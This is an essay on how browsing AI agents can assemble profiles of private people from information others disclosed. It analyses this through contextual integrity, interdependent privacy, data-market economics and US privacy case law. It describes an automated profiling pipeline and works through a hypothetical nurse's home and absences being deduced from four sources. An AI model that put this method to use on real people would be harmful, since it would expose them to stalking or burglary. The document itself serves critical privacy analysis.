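# How AI agents should handle information about third parties disclosed by others

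## What happens when an agent is asked about a person

A browsing agent is an AI model that completes a task over many steps by searching the web, opening pages and using other tools. People use these agents for research they would otherwise do by hand, such as comparing products, planning a trip or checking a claim. A user might also ask about another person, for example by typing "find out everything you can about this woman" with a name and a town. The woman may be a private individual, meaning she has no public role that would justify general scrutiny of her life.

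Three parties have a stake in that request. The user wants the information, the woman is its subject, and the disclosers are the people and organisations that revealed it, such as a relative, an employer, a sports club or sometimes the woman herself.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated profiling, describes the same three-way relationship from an attacker's side, with a stranger, an "information publisher" and a victim. The publishers are mostly universities, employers and community groups, and they seldom mean any harm. A university newsletter can hardly announce scholarship winners without naming them, for example, and the university has its own reasons to keep the page online for years. Calling the other two parties attacker and victim suits a study of attacks, but it would prejudge many ordinary requests. The user could be a stalker, but could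 also be a landlord, a recruiter, a cousin who lost touch, or the woman herself, curious about what strangers can see.

The person an agent is asked about is normally absent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their users, describes how information about someone who never uses an assistant can still reach it through another person's emails, messages and documents. In those cases the user is also disclosing that person's information. However the information reaches the agent, the person it describes cannot correct a mistake, explain an old photograph or object to the request, and will probably never learn that anyone made it. The agent has only the user's explanation for the request.

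### From a name to a profile

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's basic process to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a few lines of text. A fetch returns the contents of one page. After each step, the model reads what it has gathered and chooses the next action, until it stops and writes its answer.

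Researching a person takes more than this, because the web isn't organized by person. IcebergExplorer, a program Chen and colleagues built to measure how exposed people are, illustrates the extra steps. It starts from a full name and an affiliation, such as an employer or a university, which a language model turns into search queries. The model then scores the short text under each result on how closely it relates to the target, how much of it is new, and whether the page looks likely to lead to more information. The program opens only the pages that score well, and keeps only the passages about the target, along with any photographs and links.

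The agent then has to work out whether the page is about the right person, since a search for a nurse may well also return an estate agent and a swimmer with the same name. IcebergExplorer compares each passage with the information it already has, estimates its confidence in a match, and discards anything below a set threshold. Knowing the person's employer or town is often enough to identify the right person. A wrong match does more damage than a missed one because it adds details of a stranger's life to the record.

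Facts that pass go into a running record, which the program updates or prunes as new evidence comes in. It also reviews the record for gaps and writes new queries to fill them. If it finds that someone studied computer science, for example, it may look for an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each discovery supplies search terms for the next round, so the program can build a long profile from a name and a workplace.

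Some of the information that ends up in the record isn't stated on any page. Chen and colleagues separate facts that a source states outright, such as an email address, from facts that a reader could infer from a single text. In their example of an inference, a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on her commute and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre, and that she is 45 to 50, though she mentions neither her city nor her age.

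Other facts emerge only when an agent combines sources. Chen and colleagues describe an anonymous account that shares a conference's acceptance email, with the name blacked out, and calls the paper a "first paper". In another post, the same person praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city the post came from, which has only one university. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can search the list for that university and arrive at a name. Each post was fairly harmless by itself, and the person had taken care to redact the one that looked risky.

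In the last step, writing up, the agent can make errors that a reader of the finished report will struggle to spot. Yu and colleagues found that agents filled gaps with claims their sources did not support, and relied on whichever source they found first when two conflicted. These errors are more serious in a report on a person than in one on a product, because they become false statements about someone who has no chance to reply. They are still not a reason to dismiss what agents produce. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can already match professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers.

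### Lookups, profiles and open sources

Yu and colleagues distinguish "deep search", which looks for a specific fact, from "deep research", which combines many sources into a long report. Applied to people, this is the difference between a lookup and a profile. A lookup answers a single question about someone, such as whether a nurse holds a current licence or what her time was in Sunday's race. A profile, also called a dossier, combines information about one person from several sources.

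A lookup and a request to find everything about a person rely on the same technology and the same three actions. They differ partly in when the work ends. An agent doing a lookup can stop once it has the answer, while an agent told to find everything stops only when it runs out of leads or budget. The wording of a lookup also tends to reveal something about the user's purpose. Someone who asks whether a nurse holds a licence is probably thinking of hiring her or being treated by her, whereas a request for "everything you can" find fits almost any purpose.

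Even a single lookup can cause harm. For a woman hiding from a violent former husband, the answer to "Where does she live?" could matter more than everything else in a dossier about her.

Investigators compiled profiles from public material long before AI agents existed, a practice called open-source intelligence (OSINT). The *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) for investigators of war crimes and similar abuses, counts as open source any information that a member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes records behind a paywall, provided that anyone may pay.

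Much of this work is valuable. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used both open and first-hand sources, and its final report helped bring about a standing body to investigate crimes there. The manual also tells investigators to minimise the risk of harm to third parties and to protect the right to privacy, so even practitioners with the best of causes do not treat information as free to use just because it is publicly accessible.

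American intelligence agencies use a definition with an extra condition. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, defines OSINT as intelligence that draws exclusively on publicly or commercially available information and also addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. An analyst using that definition starts from something that someone needs to know, but the user who asks for everything about a woman hasn't specified any such need.

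Both definitions specify which sources count as open, but not who should receive the results. For most of the web's history, that second question rarely arose for private individuals because the facts about them were scattered and hard to collect. This protection is known as practical obscurity.

### Judging a flow of information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004) holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. Patients describe their symptoms to doctors and tenants show landlords proof of income without losing privacy, because people in those settings expect these flows.

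Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists the five parameters needed to describe a flow fully: sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example with the subject's consent, in confidence, in exchange for something similar, by sale, or because the law requires it.

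One of her everyday examples is the anger people feel when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage. Suppose a wife confides in a friend, who later repeats the story to a colleague.

| Parameter | The wife tells her friend | The friend tells a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The wife | The friend |
| Recipient | The friend | The colleague |
| Subject | The wife and her husband | The wife and her husband |
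| Type of information | Trouble in the marriage | Trouble in the marriage |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | None; the friend breaks the confidence |

The information is identical in both columns, but hardly anyone would treat the two conversations alike, so people don't judge privacy only by how sensitive a fact is. The husband is a subject of both conversations but a sender in neither. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests language models on it.

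Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because leaving one out makes a description ambiguous. She cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices and could interpret them differently when a parameter was missing. For example, "The hospital shared her records" could mean that the hospital sent them to a specialist or to a newspaper.

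Once the parameters are identified, the next step is to compare the flow with the norms of its setting. The online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, gives three possible results: the flow conforms to the norms, it breaches one, or no norm covers it, which can happen when a practice is new. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. A breach or a missing norm calls for further evaluation of who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For example, hospitals keep records confidential partly so that patients will speak frankly to their doctors, but a doctor may rightly report an infectious disease to health officials because that also serves health.

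Nissenbaum discusses some of the theory's weak spots. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests. Critics can reply that norms often survive because they suit the powerful. She answers that careful evaluation should expose such cases, but it may not.

Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has raised a different objection, that the five parameters leave out what the recipient will use the information for. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This omission is serious for requests about people, because a recruiter and a fraudster may want the same facts. Describing the recipient's role or attaching a condition to the transfer can capture some of the intended use, but an agent usually has to take the user's word for both.

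The request "find out everything you can about this woman" specifies only one of the five parameters, the subject. The recipient is whoever is typing, the senders are anyone who has published something about her, the type of information is unlimited, and the user has offered no condition on any of it.

### Marta

Marta, a hypothetical nurse, has no social media accounts and has never published anything about herself, but four other parties have published information about her.

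- Her sister posts photographs of family birthdays on a public account, with Marta's first name in the captions.
- Her running club publishes the results of its races, with full names and finishing times.
- Her hospital's newsletter thanks several members of staff and names the ward where Marta works.
- A former partner writes a blog about his own life, and some of the entries describe their time together.

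The sister wrote for relatives and friends, the club for its runners, and the hospital for patients and staff. Marta might well have no objection to those three disclosures. She may object to the blog, although her former partner can fairly say that the story is also his.

A browsing agent could find all four. Searching for her full name would lead it to the race results and the newsletter. The ward and the club would then help it decide whether the Marta in the birthday photographs and the woman in the blog are the same person. If it judged correctly, it could give the user one document covering her work, her family, her hobby and a past relationship. In terms of contextual integrity, the agent would then be a sender itself, passing a new kind of information, the combined account, to a recipient whom none of the four disclosers had considered.

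That recipient might be an old school friend organising a reunion, a clinic considering Marta for a job, a former patient who has become fixated on her, or a fraudster who plans to write to her posing as the hospital. Any of them could type the same request. Should an agent compile Marta's profile, and if so, for whom and within what limits?

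## How one person's disclosure exposes another

Marta has published nothing about herself, yet an agent could describe her job, her family and a past relationship. Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia named this kind of exposure "interdependent privacy" in a 2013 paper on Facebook apps. At the time, people who installed an app could let it read data about their friends, so the friends' privacy depended on a decision they had no part in. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) uses the term for any situation in which some people's actions affect other people's privacy.

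Read literally, the definition would include a burglar reading someone's diary. The survey narrows it by tracing the risk either to data that features several people, such as a group photograph, or to data that seems to concern one person but reveals something about another.

Both sources challenge the common idea of privacy as a person's right to control when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Humbert and colleagues give the example of Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own email server for 15 years to keep his messages private. He eventually realised that Google had most of them anyway, because his friends used Gmail.

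Researchers have studied the same problem under other names, including collective, multi-party, networked and peer privacy, often without citing one another. The cases they describe have much in common. Liu and Biczók (2025) observe in *Modeling interdependent privacy threats* that the person affected usually hasn't known about or consented to the disclosure. The friend or relative responsible usually means no harm, although whoever set up the data collection may be less innocent.

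### Stating, implying and granting access

The simplest way to expose someone is to state a fact about them. A hospital names a nurse's ward in its newsletter, or a friend posts a photograph with a caption naming the people in it. The discloser can see, if they think about it, that the information concerns another person.

Exposure is harder to see when people publish facts only about themselves. Genetic data is the clearest case. Suppose one person in 400 carries a rare gene variant that raises the risk of cancer. Before anyone in a family is tested, 1 in 400 is a reasonable estimate of each member's chance of carrying it. If a woman then publishes a test result showing she carries one copy of the variant, the estimate for each of her children rises to about 1 in 2, even though she disclosed nothing about them, because a child inherits one of her two copies of the gene at random. Humbert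 and colleagues describe how to extend this reasoning to a whole family with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which each person's genome depends on their parents' genomes.

Sharing genetic data can expose even a distant relative. *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in Genetic Data Sharing* (Thiebes, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues, 2024) describes how investigators found Joseph James DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", more than 40 years after his first murder. One of his distant relatives had taken a consumer genetic test and uploaded the data to a public database. Investigators matched it to DNA from the crime scenes and built a family tree that led to him. The same method could identify someone who has committed no crime.

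People can also expose others by granting access to data they have not looked at. In 2018, it came to light that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data this way through a personality quiz on Facebook. *Exploring interdependent privacy* (Franz and Benlian, 2022) reports that 270,000 people installed the quiz, which harvested the data of an estimated 87 million people, or about 320 for every installation. The company used the data to target political advertising in the 2016 American election. The Federal Trade Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion.

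Cambridge Analytica used the data in an unusual way, but many other apps had similar access. Pu and Grossklags (2015), in *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, cite a count of permissions in 9,411 popular Facebook apps. Only 206 of the apps, about 2%, asked for friends' birthdays, but people had installed them so often that the requests totaled more than 19 million. Franz and Benlian cite an estimate that the chance of at least one friend's app collecting a Facebook user's data was more than 80%.

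### Who gains and who loses

In all these cases the discloser gets the benefit and someone else bears at least part of the harm. Suppose Marta's sister gets 5 units of pleasure from posting a birthday photograph publicly and gives up 1 unit of her own privacy. She comes out 4 ahead, so she posts it. If Marta loses 7 units, the sisters are 3 units worse off between them. If Marta loses only 2, they are 2 units better off and the sister was right to post. She posts in both cases because she doesn't take Marta's loss into account.

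More generally, suppose the discloser gains *b* and loses *c*, while the subject loses *e*. A discloser who thinks only of herself goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but disclosure does more good than harm only when *b* is greater than *c* + *e*. When *b* is between *c* and *c* + *e*, she discloses even though the combined losses exceed her gain. Economists call *e* a negative externality, a term they also use for the harm factory smoke does to neighbours.

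Some concern for others reduces the problem without removing it. If Marta's sister gives Marta's loss half the weight of her own, she counts the 7 units as 3.5, which is still less than her gain of 4, so she posts. She stops only when she gives Marta's loss more than four sevenths of the weight of her own. In earlier simulations of app adoption, Pu and Grossklags similarly found that users who took their friends' well-being into account could still install apps that did those friends considerable harm.

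One person's disclosure can also benefit another. Thiebes and colleagues mention men who get tested for BRCA mutations, which cause breast cancer far more often in women, so that their daughters will know more about their own risk. Someone who ignored that benefit to others would share too little.

Marta could ask her sister to take the photograph down, but she would have to know about it and know whom to ask. Neither is likely when an acquaintance uploads an address book to an app. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* calls such cases "impossible personal data management", which it distinguishes from bad management. European data protection law doesn't clearly solve the problem. It exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, and Franz and Benlian doubt whether that exemption should cover giving a company the details of several hundred contacts.

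### Why data about others sells cheaply

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows why the price a company pays for people's data often won't reflect what they lose. In the paper's model, a platform makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer of money or a free service in exchange for their data.

Their opening example has two people, and the platform values what it learns about each at 1. The first person values her privacy at one half, so she sells her data. If the two are so alike that one's data reveals nearly everything about the other, the second person then has almost no privacy left to protect and will accept a price close to zero. Her sale in turn exposes the first person, whose price also drops to nearly zero. The platform gains more than the second person loses if she values her privacy at less than 1. If she values it at 100, she loses far more than anyone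 gains, and the price is still close to zero.

The full model allows for people who are only somewhat alike and for data that is only a noisy guide to what the platform wants to know. Suppose both people value their privacy at *v*, and the characteristics that interest the platform have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*. The price each receives is then

*v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / [2(4 − *ρ*²)]

With no correlation, this comes to 0.50*v*. It falls to 0.41*v* at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.22*v* at 0.9. Above a correlation of about 0.85, the platform pays less for both people's data than it would pay for one person's alone.

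This can leave people worse off. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and both people value their privacy at 2, twice what the information is worth to the platform. Neither should sell. But if one does, the other loses 0.81 despite doing nothing. Selling her own data as well would raise her loss to 1.25, and the platform pays her 0.44, exactly the difference. Both sell, each ends up 0.81 worse off, and the platform makes about 0.37.

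The sisters would each have been better off if both had refused. Refusal is also stable, because at that price neither has a reason to sell as long as the other refuses. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible. That seems reasonable for a large company dealing with millions of strangers, but it's probably too pessimistic for two sisters who can talk to each other.

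Some people value their privacy more than the platform gains from their data. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market works well if these people's data is unrelated to anyone else's. It fails if even one of them resembles someone who cares little about privacy and sells his data, provided that she values her own privacy enough. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this and can make it worse. In some cases people would be better off with no data market at all. Acemoglu and colleagues propose, as a less drastic remedy, that an intermediary transform each person's data before passing it on, so that it no longer helps to predict anyone else.

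The model is very simple, and a correlation of 0.9 between two people is extreme. At 0.5, the price drops by less than a fifth. However, each further person who shares can only lower the price, and most people resemble a great many others. The model also suggests that people who give their data away for next to nothing may value their privacy a great deal but have concluded that other people have already given it away. This undermines the popular argument that such people can't value their privacy much.

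### Disclosure about people who have locked their accounts

*Your Privacy Is Your Friend's Privacy* (2018), a study of social networks, distinguishes self-disclosure, in which people reveal their own private information, from co-disclosure, in which other users reveal it. It measured how far co-disclosure could lead to actual privacy harm and found the harm significant. Co-disclosure also revealed different details about a person's identity than self-disclosure did, so people who check only their own posts get an incomplete idea of what others can learn about them.

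*Protecting Privacy on Social Media* (Alsarkal, Zhang and Xu, 2019) studied people who had tried to avoid exposure on Twitter, now called X, by making their accounts "protected", which hid their posts from everyone except approved followers. From a random sample of a million accounts, the researchers selected 2,608 protected ones that seemed to belong to active users in the United States. They then searched for other people's public posts that revealed the account holder's name, age, birthday, home address or similar details.

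They classified these disclosures by whether the friend started the exchange and whether the post stated the fact outright. The examples below illustrate the four combinations.

| | The post states the fact | A reader can infer the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The friend brings her up | A post about visiting her home in Washington | A "happy birthday" message, whose date gives away her birthday |
| The friend reacts to her post | A public reply that uses her full name | A public reply about a "girls' night out", which suggests her gender |

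Disclosures continued after people locked their accounts, and included photographs, birth dates and home addresses. This was partly because Twitter made a reply to a protected post public if the person replying had a public account, even though the original post stayed hidden.

Locking an account led friends to mention the person less often and state fewer facts about them outright, but it did not significantly change disclosures through replies or inference. Twitter showed a lock icon beside a protected user's name, so friends may have respected that signal when they recognised that they were disclosing something. When replying, they may have felt that the account holder had started the conversation, and few people think of a birthday greeting as disclosing a date of birth.

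Alsarkal and colleagues couldn't tell whether friends had noticed the icon, and people who lock their accounts may also change in other ways. For example, someone who posts less will probably come up less often in other people's posts. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline happened because friends were being considerate, but this hardly affects the finding that disclosure continued.

### What friends' privacy is worth to people

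If disclosers gave other people's losses their full weight, the externality would disappear. Pu and Grossklags tried to measure how much weight disclosers give those losses, using conjoint analysis, a market research method in which participants rank versions of a product that differ in several features at once. Researchers then use the rankings to work out what price difference would offset a change in each feature.

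The study used social apps that collected different amounts of information about users and their friends. Participants valued their friends' full profiles at $1.56 in total when the app didn't need the friends' data to function, and at $0.98 when the data made the app work better. Those totals come to at most three cents per friend. According to Penn State, where the two researchers worked, participants valued their own information more than that of all their friends combined.

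*Towards a Model on the Factors Influencing Social App Users' Valuation* (Pu and Grossklags, 2016) repeated the earlier study with a screening task to weed out careless participants. Each participant ranked nine apps that varied in price, popularity among friends, and the data collected about the user and about friends. A "full profile" included email addresses, birthdays, locations and all photographs. The results broadly confirmed the earlier ones, although the dollar amounts shifted a little. Participants' valuations again depended on whether the app needed the data, but surprisingly little.

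The figure of three cents a friend probably exaggerates people's indifference, because it comes from dividing by the number of friends. Someone ranking apps is likely to treat "my friends' data" as one item, and a person with 900 friends probably wouldn't put three times as high a price on it as a person with 300. Other methods also suggest that people care more about their friends' data. Pu and Grossklags cite a 2013 survey of 199 Facebook users, by Krasnova and colleagues, in which people were frequently more worried about the release of their friends' data than of their own. Survey respondents can express worry without giving anything up, as they would have to when ranking apps, so both results may well be right.

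Another possibility is that people share their friends' data because it doesn't occur to them that they are doing so. Franz and Benlian tested this with a framework that Kamleitner and Mitchell had proposed in 2019. It sets out three steps that a person has to take, in order, to protect someone else's data:

1. Realise that a transfer of data is taking place.
2. Recognise that the data belongs to someone else as well.
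3. Respect that person's rights, for example by asking first or by not sharing.

In their illustration, a traveller called Ada asks a passer-by to recommend somewhere to stay. The woman agrees to help only if Ada first gives her the name and phone number of Ada's father, and perhaps a picture of him. Ada refuses. She then opens a booking app and taps "Allow" when it asks for access to her contacts, which include the details of her father and nearly everyone else she knows. Ada was willing to protect her father's privacy when the passer-by asked about him. On the phone she never reaches the third step, respecting his privacy, because nothing about the button suggests that she is handing anything over, and she thinks of the contacts as hers.

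In their experiment, Franz and Benlian showed 330 Instagram users a scenario modelled on one of Instagram's prompts to share other people's information. Some participants saw a version with a nudge, a small design change that made the people whose data was at stake more noticeable. The nudge made participants 62% less likely to disclose those people's information. Participants' answers to questions about the three steps also fitted the proposed order. The nudge was associated with greater realisation, which was associated with greater recognition, then greater respect, and finally less disclosure.

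It is easier to choose well in an imagined scenario than in real life, when the user is in a hurry to use the app. The 62% is also a relative reduction, so the number of people a nudge would protect depends on how many users would otherwise have shared. And because the researchers varied only the nudge, the evidence for the order of the steps comes from a statistical analysis of questionnaire answers and is less certain than the effect itself. Still, a change in wording or layout is unlikely to have had such a large effect if people had already considered their friends' interests and dismissed them. This suggests that much of the problem is inattention, which an app or an AI agent could help reduce.

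### Predicting a person from their contacts

Even friends who are careful about what they disclose can reveal information about a person, because people tend to resemble those they spend time with. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) measured how much of what a person writes could in principle be predicted from what their friends have written. They collected about 31 million Twitter posts from 13,905 users in 927 networks, each made up of one person and the 15 contacts that person mentioned most often.

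For each person, the researchers estimated the entropy of the text, which measures in bits how uncertain the next word is given everything before it. The average was about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 100 equally likely words, while a typical user has a vocabulary of about 5,000. They used a mathematical result called Fano's inequality to calculate from the entropy the highest share of next words that any method could predict correctly. Using a person's own past posts, that maximum averaged 53%.

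The researchers then used only the posts of the person's contacts. Eight or nine contacts were enough to reach the same ceiling. Extrapolating to more contacts, they estimated a limit of about 61% from contacts alone and 64% with the person's own posts included. Dividing the first limit by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the posts of a person's contacts provide 95% of the achievable predictive accuracy, even if the person has deleted their account or never had one.

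The 95% figure makes the contribution of real friends look much larger than it is. When Bagrow and colleagues repeated the calculation with unrelated users in place of the real contacts, the ceiling still reached about 51%. Strangers therefore supply some 80% of the achievable accuracy, because they write the same language and discuss the same news. Real friends add about ten percentage points. The study also made no actual predictions, and guessing someone's next word is very different from knowing their address or their illnesses. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, likewise presents the method as a way of finding an upper limit.

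Later work found that strangers' movements can also help predict where a person goes. Chen, Kelty and Foucault Welles (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, compared a person's friends with strangers who happened to be in the same places at the same times. Friends' movements could replace up to 94% of the predictive information in the person's own movements, and strangers' movements could replace up to 85%. Three to seven strangers were as informative as the person's closest friend. Someone who chooses their friends carefully could therefore still be predictable from the movements of other people at their gym.

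Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, studied facts that people more obviously want to keep private. A shadow profile is a set of inferences about someone who isn't on a platform, drawn from its members' data. Garcia tested how well the data of a social network's existing members would have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined, and checked the predictions against the profiles those people later created. Prediction improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and the two effects multiplied each other. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, had already found that members' email contacts could reveal a substantial share of the relationships between people who had never joined.

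None of this proves that any company keeps such profiles. Garcia cautioned only that platforms could build them, Science News reported in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. He had used only the most basic public information, so a platform with private data could presumably make more accurate predictions. Such predictions will still be wrong about some people.

### Whether having friends implies consent

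One might object that people know their friends talk about them and accept this in return for company and support. The stories are often the friends' stories too. If Marta could veto every mention of herself, her former partner couldn't write about several years of his own life, and her sister would need permission to share pictures of her own birthday party. A rule that strict would do more damage to ordinary life than most of the disclosures it prevented.

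Much of this is right, which is a good reason not to treat every disclosure about another person as a wrong. But people accept only particular kinds of exposure, to particular audiences. Under contextual integrity, passing on news to other friends fits the norms of friendship, while sending a contact list to an advertising company doesn't. Ada's father presumably expects her to mention him in conversation, but that doesn't mean he has agreed to her giving his number and photograph to a booking app. Ada herself refused to give them to a stranger in the street.

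The objection also holds only if people could have chosen otherwise. Nobody chooses their relatives, and DeAngelo's exposure came through a distant one. Garcia used friends' data to predict details about people who had not yet joined the network and so had agreed to nothing. The account holders Alsarkal studied had asked for privacy in a way that their friends could see. A person could avoid such exposure only by giving up friends altogether, so it is unreasonable to treat keeping them as consent.

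De Brouwer (2019), in *Privacy Self Management and the Issue of Privacy Externalities*, argues that asking for everyone's consent would be disproportionate, and proposes that individuals should owe one another a duty of care, which would give people some protection without a veto. Under such a duty, Marta's sister could post the party photographs but would be expected to think first about who could see them and whether they showed where Marta lives. The duty would be hard to enforce and would burden people who mean no harm. It would also do little about profiles assembled from several sources, since Marta's sister, running club and hospital could each take reasonable care and a stranger could still combine what they disclosed to find her.

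## Whether information that others made public is free to use

A stranger who tracked Marta down through her sister, her club and her hospital could point out that all three had put the information on the open web. The developer of the agent that helped him could say the same. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. The facts about Marta are public.
2. Anyone who may read each fact may read them all.
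3. Compiling the facts adds nothing to what people may already read.
4. Therefore an agent may compile them.

The argument is attractive partly because the agent doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. It also fits how people treat single facts: nobody thinks badly of a colleague who looks up Marta's race time. Whether it justifies compiling a whole profile depends mostly on what "public" means and whether putting the facts together adds nothing.

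### Accessible, widely known, or published by the subject

A fact may be public in the sense that it is accessible to a stranger without a password or a trick, that it is widely known, or that the person it concerns chose to publish it. A minister's resignation speech is public in all three senses. Marta's time in a club race is accessible, but perhaps a hundred people have read it, and the club, not Marta, posted it.

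The facts about Marta are public if "public" only means accessible. But the usual reasons for thinking public facts harmless depend on the facts being widely known or published by the person they describe. Repeating a widely known fact does little damage because anyone likely to misuse it already knows it, and a person who publishes something about herself has accepted some of the risk. Neither reason applies to a detail that someone else posted and few people have read.

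In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that disclosing a fact once makes it public forever. People tell someone nearly everything about themselves at some point, so such a rule would leave almost nothing private. The Court cited an earlier case in which the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of its disciplinary hearings on 40 squadron noticeboards, mostly without names. When law students later asked for copies, the Court allowed the release only with identifying details removed, because many people at the Academy might never have known who a cadet was or might have since forgotten him.

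European regulators also consider who published the information. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidance on collecting web data to train AI models, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB says that posting data about yourself does not amount to consenting to others scraping it for a particular purpose, but that, as a rule of thumb, people are more likely to expect others to use data that they made visible to everyone themselves. Marta did not make any of her information public herself. The EDPB also suggests that people may not reasonably be aware of what a freely searchable directory of names and addresses reveals about them.

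### Practical obscurity

Someone who may read each of several public facts, such as a race result and an item in a hospital newsletter, may usually read them all. However, acts that are allowed individually aren't always allowed together. Anyone may stand outside Marta's building for a minute, but a man who does so every evening for a month is stalking her. Some websites are also open to human readers but exclude programs, using a CAPTCHA test or a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. Permission for a person to read such a site doesn't automatically extend to an agent.

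In the past, practical obscurity meant that the step hardly mattered for private individuals. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* recounts how the case of that name brought the idea into American freedom of information law. The case began when a CBS correspondent and a press group requested the "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, whose family company Pennsylvania's crime commission had described as dominated by organised crime. A rap sheet is the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and the FBI held them on more than 24 million people.

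The requesters asked only for "matters of public record". They argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so Medico's privacy interest in a list of them was close to zero. The permissive argument, that information others made public is free to use, is almost identical.

All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the sheet. Seven joined an opinion that found a "vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. They reasoned that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

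The Court had reason to think that compiling information adds something. The government had spent money preparing and indexing the summaries, and nobody would have needed to request them if their contents had been freely available. Similarly, a user would have no reason to ask an agent for a profile that told him nothing new.

The decision's legal reach is much narrower than its reasoning because it interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which governs what federal agencies must release. The Court noted that invasion-of-privacy lawsuits and claims of a constitutional right would raise different questions. It cited a 1975 case in which the Constitution barred a state from punishing anyone for publishing a dead rape victim's name taken from public records. American law may therefore let an agency withhold a compilation while leaving a private person free to assemble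 much the same facts from courthouse files.

Basing privacy on how hard information is to collect also has a problem. Paleka and colleagues found that agents have made investigating an ordinary person far cheaper. If the facts were private only because they were hard to collect, one could argue that they are no longer private. On this view, practical obscurity was a side effect of paper records, and nobody had a right to it.

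I think this confuses how a protection arose with whether people have reason to keep it.

Walls were built to hold up roofs and keep out the rain, but they also kept outsiders from overhearing conversations. Hidden microphones let outsiders listen anyway, but they didn't make those conversations public.

### How harmless facts combine

According to the mosaic argument, a set of facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The American government relied on this argument for years to withhold documents that looked harmless, because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together. The argument applies just as well to information about a nurse like Marta. Suppose the four parties who wrote about her included a few ordinary details.

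| Source | Detail | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Former partner's blog | He moved out, and she kept the flat over the bakery | She probably lives alone, above a bakery |
| Sister's photograph, 14 March | The bakery's sign is behind them, and the caption mentions the last of Marta's four night shifts | Which bakery it is, and when one run of shifts ended |
| Hospital newsletter | It names her ward and explains the ward's new rota, four nights on and four off | Her shifts repeat every eight days |
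| Running club | It lists her as an entrant in a race in another town on 19 April | She will be away on one of her days off |

Marta worked the nights of 11 to 14 March, so her next shifts fall on 19 to 22 March and 27 to 30 March. A stranger now knows where she lives, which nights her flat is empty, which mornings she is likely to be asleep and when she will be out of town. A swapped shift would make some of these dates wrong, but a burglar or a stalker could still use the others.

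Compiling the published facts added to what people could already read, because no page stated that Marta's flat would be empty on 27 March. A defender of the permissive view, which holds that compiling adds nothing, can reply that the facts already implied this and the agent only drew the conclusion. That is logically correct, but nobody can act on a conclusion until someone has drawn it.

One of the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues produced about volunteers contained such a conclusion. One of its timelines suggested that a current relationship might date back to 2017, while another listed an earlier relationship from 2017 to 2019. The volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed an infidelity they had thought well hidden.

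People also seem to react to compilation itself. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. Most of the relevant comments expressed concern, even though names and school affiliations were often already public. Viral posts attract people who are already upset, so the comments are weak evidence of how common this concern is. They do suggest that people who are concerned object to more than the publication of the individual facts.

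The Supreme Court came close to adopting the mosaic argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records, almost 12,900 data points, from Timothy Carpenter's phone company without a warrant. The government argued that Carpenter had already shared his location with the company. The Court held, by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant for such records. Officers had always been able to follow a suspect for a short time, but a record of someone's movements over months could reveal their family life, politics, religion and sexual relationships. Tracking someone for that long had usually been too expensive, and the majority did not want cheap technology to remove the protection this had given people.

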